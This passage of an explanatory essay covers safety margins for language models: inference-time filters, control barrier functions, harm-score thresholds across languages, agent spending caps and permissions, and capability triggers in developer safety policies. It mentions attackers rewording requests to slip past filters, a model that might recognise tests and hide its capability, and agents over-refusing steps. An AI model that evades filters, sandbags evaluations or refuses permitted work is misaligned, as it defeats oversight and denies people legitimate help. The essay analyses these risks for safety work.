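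On one set of attacks, the success rate against a model called R1-Onevision fell from 69% to 6%. On another, the success rate against LlamaV-o1 fell from 63% to 6%. Accuracy on a mathematics test hardly changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%. However, the researchers chose the inserted phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks on which they tested it, so it might work less well against other attacks.

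They also found that GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses safe once their score passed the threshold, and that higher scores brought little improvement. They conclude that developers should aim to clear a threshold instead of maximising the score.

This differs from the example with normal distributions, where a stricter threshold always catches more harm. The remaining 10% may be replies that the scoring model wrongly rates as very safe. A larger margin can't catch those, just as braking earlier doesn't help if the sensor doesn't detect the wall. GPT-4's errors could also account for some of the 10%.

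A filter also needs the model to propose at least one safe step. When the model was under attack, even the best of 20 candidate steps fell below the threshold without the inserted words, while two candidates were enough to find one that met it when the words were included.

LARA, from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, has the model write several complete replies and picks the one with the highest

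reward − λ × cost.

The developer uses a small set of prompts to find λ. In theory, a larger λ never raises the average cost, so a simple search can find the value at which the average just meets the limit. For one model, this value was 0.6. The average cost exceeded the limit at smaller values, while raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made replies only slightly less harmful.

If users' prompts might differ from the calibration prompts, the paper suggests recalculating λ on many resampled versions of the calibration set and using one of the higher results. This would add a margin to λ, but the researchers did not test how much protection it gives.

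They also found that when GPT-4o-mini was used as a judge, its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models. If a judge partly merges the two qualities, its ratings can hide how much helpfulness is lost to a safety margin. This may also have affected the GPT-4 comparisons for HC-RLHF, although HC-RLHF's own reward model also scored its replies higher.

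### Control barrier functions for text

A language model represents each *token*, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada treated the layers as time steps, which let them apply a control barrier function (CBF). Their filter adjusts the first token's numbers so that the last token's toxicity score stays below a threshold. The adjustment affects the last token only indirectly, so the filter needs a high-order CBF.

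That filter lets the score come as close to the threshold as it likes. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add an explicit margin ε. They build the condition from the function

V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. The filter has to push h back up whenever it drops below a chosen target.

The test used a toy model with only two tokens, a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and a target of 0.3. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with the margin and 0.08 with the older filter. Control effort rose 56-fold, from 0.43 to 24.2. No undisturbed run crossed the threshold with either filter, so the extra effort prevented no violations in those conditions.

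The benefit appeared when an adversary disturbed the filter's adjustments. With a disturbance of 0.10, the older filter crossed the threshold in 55% of runs and the new one in 18%. With a disturbance of 0.20, the rates were 78% and 65%. The margin also failed in 1.3% of undisturbed runs, although in theory it should always hold. Singh and colleagues suspect that the time between updates caused these failures, since the proof assumes continuous control. The proof also assumes unlimited adjustments.

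The filter needs a smooth classifier, so it may have to use an approximation of the real one. If the approximation is wrong by at most η, a margin of ε leaves a real margin of at least ε − η. For example, if ε is 0.1 and η is 0.04, the real margin is at least 0.06. This is the same subtraction as for a robot's position error, but someone has to establish the bound η. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models, which choose tokens at random and have a fixed number of separate layers.

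*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the idea to working language models. It trains classifiers on a model's internal activity, treats them as control barrier functions and steers the model away from states that they mark as unsafe. It substantially reduced successful attacks and unsafe replies across several families of models. Its guarantees depend on the learned functions capturing the intended safety property, which a developer can't take for granted.

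### Harm scores in low-resource languages

A change of language can use up a model's safety margin. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer.

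The researchers then found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and used a request's position along it as a harm score. The score still separated the two kinds of request in most low-resource languages, but harmful requests scored lower than before, so they were less likely to reach the range in which the models refuse.

In the earlier example, suppose a new language lowers every score by 1. A threshold of 1.0 now misses 50% of harmful requests instead of 16%. Even a threshold of 0.5 misses 31%, so the old margin is far too small. Moving the threshold to 0 restores the original error rates. But if the new language lowers only the harmful scores, a threshold of 0 refuses half of all harmless requests, because the two groups now overlap more.

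Aziz and colleagues recalibrated the threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. Their method strengthened the harm signal inside the model when the classifier marked a request as harmful, and removed the signal for harmless requests. Across six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

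Calibrating only on other languages was less reliable. It helped two models but made the third, Llama, worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. The gap between Llama's refusal rates for the two kinds of request was 26.6 points with no intervention, 19.0 with calibration only on other languages, and 41.5 with examples from the target language.

Recalibration didn't close the whole gap either. For the Qwen model, the classifier had correctly marked 68% of the harmful requests that still got through. The model answered these despite the stronger signal. A better threshold can't fix those cases, because the fallback failed.

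### Limits on software agents

A software agent is a language model that can act, for example by buying things, sending messages or changing files. A developer can apply the safety margin to the agent's actions instead of to a harm score.

**Spending caps.** Suppose an agent has a budget of $1,000 and can spend at most $2 a minute. Its spending records arrive 30 minutes late, and stopping it takes another 5 minutes. The agent can therefore spend up to $70 more than the records show before it stops, so the developer should cap recorded spending at $930. This $70 margin is like the robot's reaction distance. Ten such agents sharing the budget need a margin of $700, which leaves a cap of $300. If the payment system deducts each charge from the budget before approving it, the delay disappears and the cap can equal the budget.

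**Confirmation before irreversible actions.** Asking a person to approve an irreversible action is like stopping a robot before it enters a state it can't recover from. But too many requests can make the reviewer careless. Suppose the 20 riskiest of an agent's 1,000 actions include 80% of its serious mistakes. A reviewer who sees only those 20 and catches 90% of the mistakes among them stops 72% of all serious mistakes. Requiring approval for all 1,000 actions is a larger margin, but it stops fewer serious mistakes if the reviewer then catches only 50% of them. Developers can also make actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for a month, so that fewer need approval.

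Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do when the model misjudges a request. For example, an agent that can read a database but not change it can't damage it. Narrow permissions also make some legitimate tasks impossible. The agent must then report that it lacks the tool it needs, without inventing a result or looking for a way around the restriction.

Hounie and colleagues tested how well a small model chose between calling a tool, asking a question, saying that it lacked the right tool and answering directly. Training with average constraints made it better at recognising a missing tool but worse at asking questions. Separate constraints for each example improved both more evenly. The loss on the worst 5% of examples fell from 18 to 9.4, with no clear change in the main training objective. The test was multiple-choice, so it doesn't show what an agent would do with real permissions.

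Over-refusal is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because a refusal at one step can stop the whole task. If every refusal ends the task, an agent that refuses 5% of steps at random completes about 60% of ten-step tasks. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test with protein-design tools in which three of six models refused every task.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

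**There is no agreed distance to harm.** Two engineers can measure the same 20 cm, but a harm score of 0.2 means whatever the classifier's training made it mean. Safe RLHF's cost model shows how this can go wrong. It learns from comparisons, using

P(reply A is more harmful than reply B) = σ(cost of A − cost of B),

where σ turns the difference into a probability. Adding 5 to every cost changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone can't say where zero is. Safe RLHF adds safe and unsafe labels to fix the zero point. HC-RLHF leaves out that part of the training, so its confidence bound can be statistically correct without zero being the point where harm begins.

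Even the labels may not be enough to keep safe replies below the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that five replies give ten comparisons but only five labels, and that the comparisons can push the less cautious of two safe replies above the limit. In one of their examples, Safe RLHF's cost model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith.

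Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model directly on safe and unsafe labels, and report that it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. They label any reply that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. This builds a margin into the labels, where it is hard to see or measure later.

The best reply to this objection is that a score doesn't need a physical unit if its error rate is known. Conformal calibration on past harmful requests can set the threshold so that, on average, 5% of new ones from the same source score below it. In the example with normal distributions, that threshold is about 0.36, and 36% of harmless requests would score above it and be refused. The results in low-resource languages support this reply, since a few dozen examples repaired much of the damage, but people still have to agree on which examples are harmful.

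**Nothing limits how fast a reply can approach the threshold.** The wall robot has to pass through 0.5 m on its way from 1 m to the wall, which gives a filter time to slow it down. A single sentence can take a harmless reply past the threshold, so a buffer zone gives little warning and there is no obvious equivalent of a barrier gain. SafeThink is a partial exception, because correcting the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to keep the rest safe. Developers can also check a finished reply before anyone sees it, an option they don't have with robots. With agents, they can set a speed limit themselves, like the $2 a minute in the spending example.

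**An adversary may choose the inputs.** Someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request, whereas a robot's sensor errors aren't chosen to make it hit a wall. At a threshold of 0.5, one harmful request has a 6.7% chance of getting through. If each new wording gets an independent score, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 50%. Keeping that chance at 6.7% would require a threshold of about −0.46, which would refuse 68% of harmless requests. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than these independent attempts.

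Calibration doesn't solve the problem of requests designed to get past the filter, because they are not exchangeable with those used to set the threshold. HC-RLHF's guarantee excludes them for the same reason. Spending caps and narrow permissions are more reliable if software outside the model enforces them, because they then don't depend on how the model or a classifier interprets a request. But they can't prevent harm from text alone or from actions the agent is allowed to take.

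## Safety margins in capability thresholds for AI models

A harm-score threshold applies to one request at a time, but developers also set thresholds for a whole model. For example, a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon needs stronger safeguards than earlier models did. That capability level is the true limit. Developers test only at intervals, and safeguards take time to build, so the *trigger*, the test result at which developers start to act, has to be below that limit.

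### Where to put the trigger

Suppose a measured capability doubles every four months, and testing a model and installing safeguards together take two months. In that time the capability grows by a factor of 2^(2/4) = 1.41, so the developer has to act at 1/1.41, or 71%, of the dangerous level. In general,

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D),

where L is the lead time and D is the doubling time. The lead time works like the wall robot's reaction time. It should include the wait for the next test, because a developer's models may pass the trigger the day after a test.

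| What the lead time covers | Lead time | Trigger if capability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and safeguards | 2 months | 71% | 50% |
| The same, with tests every 3 months | 5 months | 42% | 18% |
| The same, with tests every 6 months | 8 months | 25% | 6% |

The last column shows what happens if progress becomes twice as fast. A developer who keeps the 71% trigger will then reach the dangerous level after one month, a month before the safeguards are ready.

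Some safeguards are likely to take longer than two months. One example in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is an automated way to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's defences. Anthropic set this goal on 19 February 2026 and met it on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target date. At a four-month doubling time, those seven and a half months alone would put the trigger at 27%.

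The formula requires a measure that keeps growing, which rules out test scores capped at 100%. One candidate is the *time horizon*, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. If danger began at 100 hours, an illustrative figure, a two-month lead time would put the trigger at 68 hours. At that rate of growth, public models would pass the trigger in about five months.

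### When tests miss part of the capability

A test measures only what testers get the model to do, and that depends on their *elicitation* methods, such as the prompts, tools and number of attempts they give it. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, so a single-attempt test can greatly understate what the model can do for a user who tries repeatedly and can recognise a correct answer.

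In a 2024 review of its own tests, Anthropic (2026) found that some left out basic techniques such as picking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. If tests bring out only 80% of a model's capability, the 71% trigger has to fall to 57%.

It would be a larger problem if a model recognised a test and hid what it could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows for this possibility. More tests of the same kind wouldn't average out the resulting underestimate, just as more readings don't correct a sensor with a constant offset.

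### The European code

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers of the most capable models define criteria for acceptable risk, such as capability tiers, and add a safety margin when they apply those criteria. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take account of capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. It must also allow for safeguards failing or being circumvented. The trigger formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that safeguards work once installed.

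The code doesn't set a size for the margin, so developers have to choose and justify one. METR's (2025) template, which is based on the code, also gives no size, requiring only "appropriate safety margins".

### Developers' buffers since 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy also had a scaling buffer, under which tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) short of dangerous capabilities.

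Such a buffer runs out sooner when progress is faster. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months. At double the rate of progress, which the policy equates with 81-fold growth a year, it lasts 4.9 months.

In October 2024, after the buffer's first year in practice, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, which it considered a minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. The longer interval was meant to prevent rushed tests, but it allows more progress between them, which uses up more of the margin. If that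 progress doubles, a sixfold buffer could run out before the next test.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which leaves the distance to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. I think this was sensible, because the company took a precaution without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

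Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. Version 3.4, from July 2026, pairs each capability threshold with the company's own plans and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The table of thresholds has no numerical buffer. For automated research, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it doesn't set any.

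Google DeepMind built a buffer into its tests by setting an alert threshold below the critical capability level. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 introduced these "early warning evaluations", in which the threshold is meant to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but, in the company's judgement, did not reach the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

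### Anthropic's decision in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

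In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

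The same day, METR published a wider study based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

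Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The day before the filing, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

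The width of METR's range is a good reason to act before the measured figure reaches two. If the true factor can be 0.9 above the estimate, as the range suggests, the estimate would have to be below about 1.1 to show that the factor was under two. August's estimate of 1.97 was well above that, and so well inside the buffer zone. This is only a rough guide, because the range reflects different ways of analysing the data and isn't a strict error bound.

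### What acting on expectation costs and prevents

A false alarm would place a relatively small burden on Anthropic, because meeting the threshold doesn't require it to stop development. At that point, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to check the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings. At least one external party must also review any risk report that covers models over the threshold and leaves out important information. Delaying development would be a much greater burden. The policy commits the company to do so, as needed, if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

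Waiting until acceleration is observed could have worse consequences. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) dates the faster pace to October 2025, a year before METR finished its study. If the estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in that year as it would have made in two years at the old rate. In the filing, the company also acknowledges that it has previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

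Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also argues that the acceleration could compound. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research labour would have to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She estimates that the increase needed today is about ten times, because new ideas become harder to find. These figures are uncertain and depend on the model, but if she is right about compounding, the doubling time will shorten while a developer is still building safeguards, and a trigger based on the old doubling time would be too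 high.

Outsiders can't check a decision based on expectation, which is its main weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models and most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the expected size and date of the acceleration. A less careful company could use the same freedom to predict too little acceleration and leave its safeguards unchanged.

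An early decision also helps only if the company uses the extra time. When it announced the decision, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

### Who sets the margin

Critics can point out that these margins are rarely stated as numbers and that the companies they bind can change them. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic publishes each change, so outsiders can see when a threshold changes but can't prevent it.

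The largest change was to the original commitment to pause. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may justify a different policy, but it also lets competition influence how much margin the company keeps.

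*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggests setting the risk threshold for one safety level at a hundredth of the next level's. If the higher level began at a risk of one in 10,000 a year before safeguards, the lower one would begin at one in a million.

The usual reply is that nobody can yet measure such risks accurately enough. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A precise margin calculated from such a survey would be little better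 than a guess. METR also asked for more leading indicators.

This reply is convincing for the capability measurements but much less convincing for the lead time, because a developer knows how often it tests and can record how long its safeguards take to build. If it tests every six months and needs seven and a half months to build a safeguard, its lead time is 13.5 months. At a four-month doubling time, it would have to act at about 10% of the dangerous level, even if its tests were perfect.
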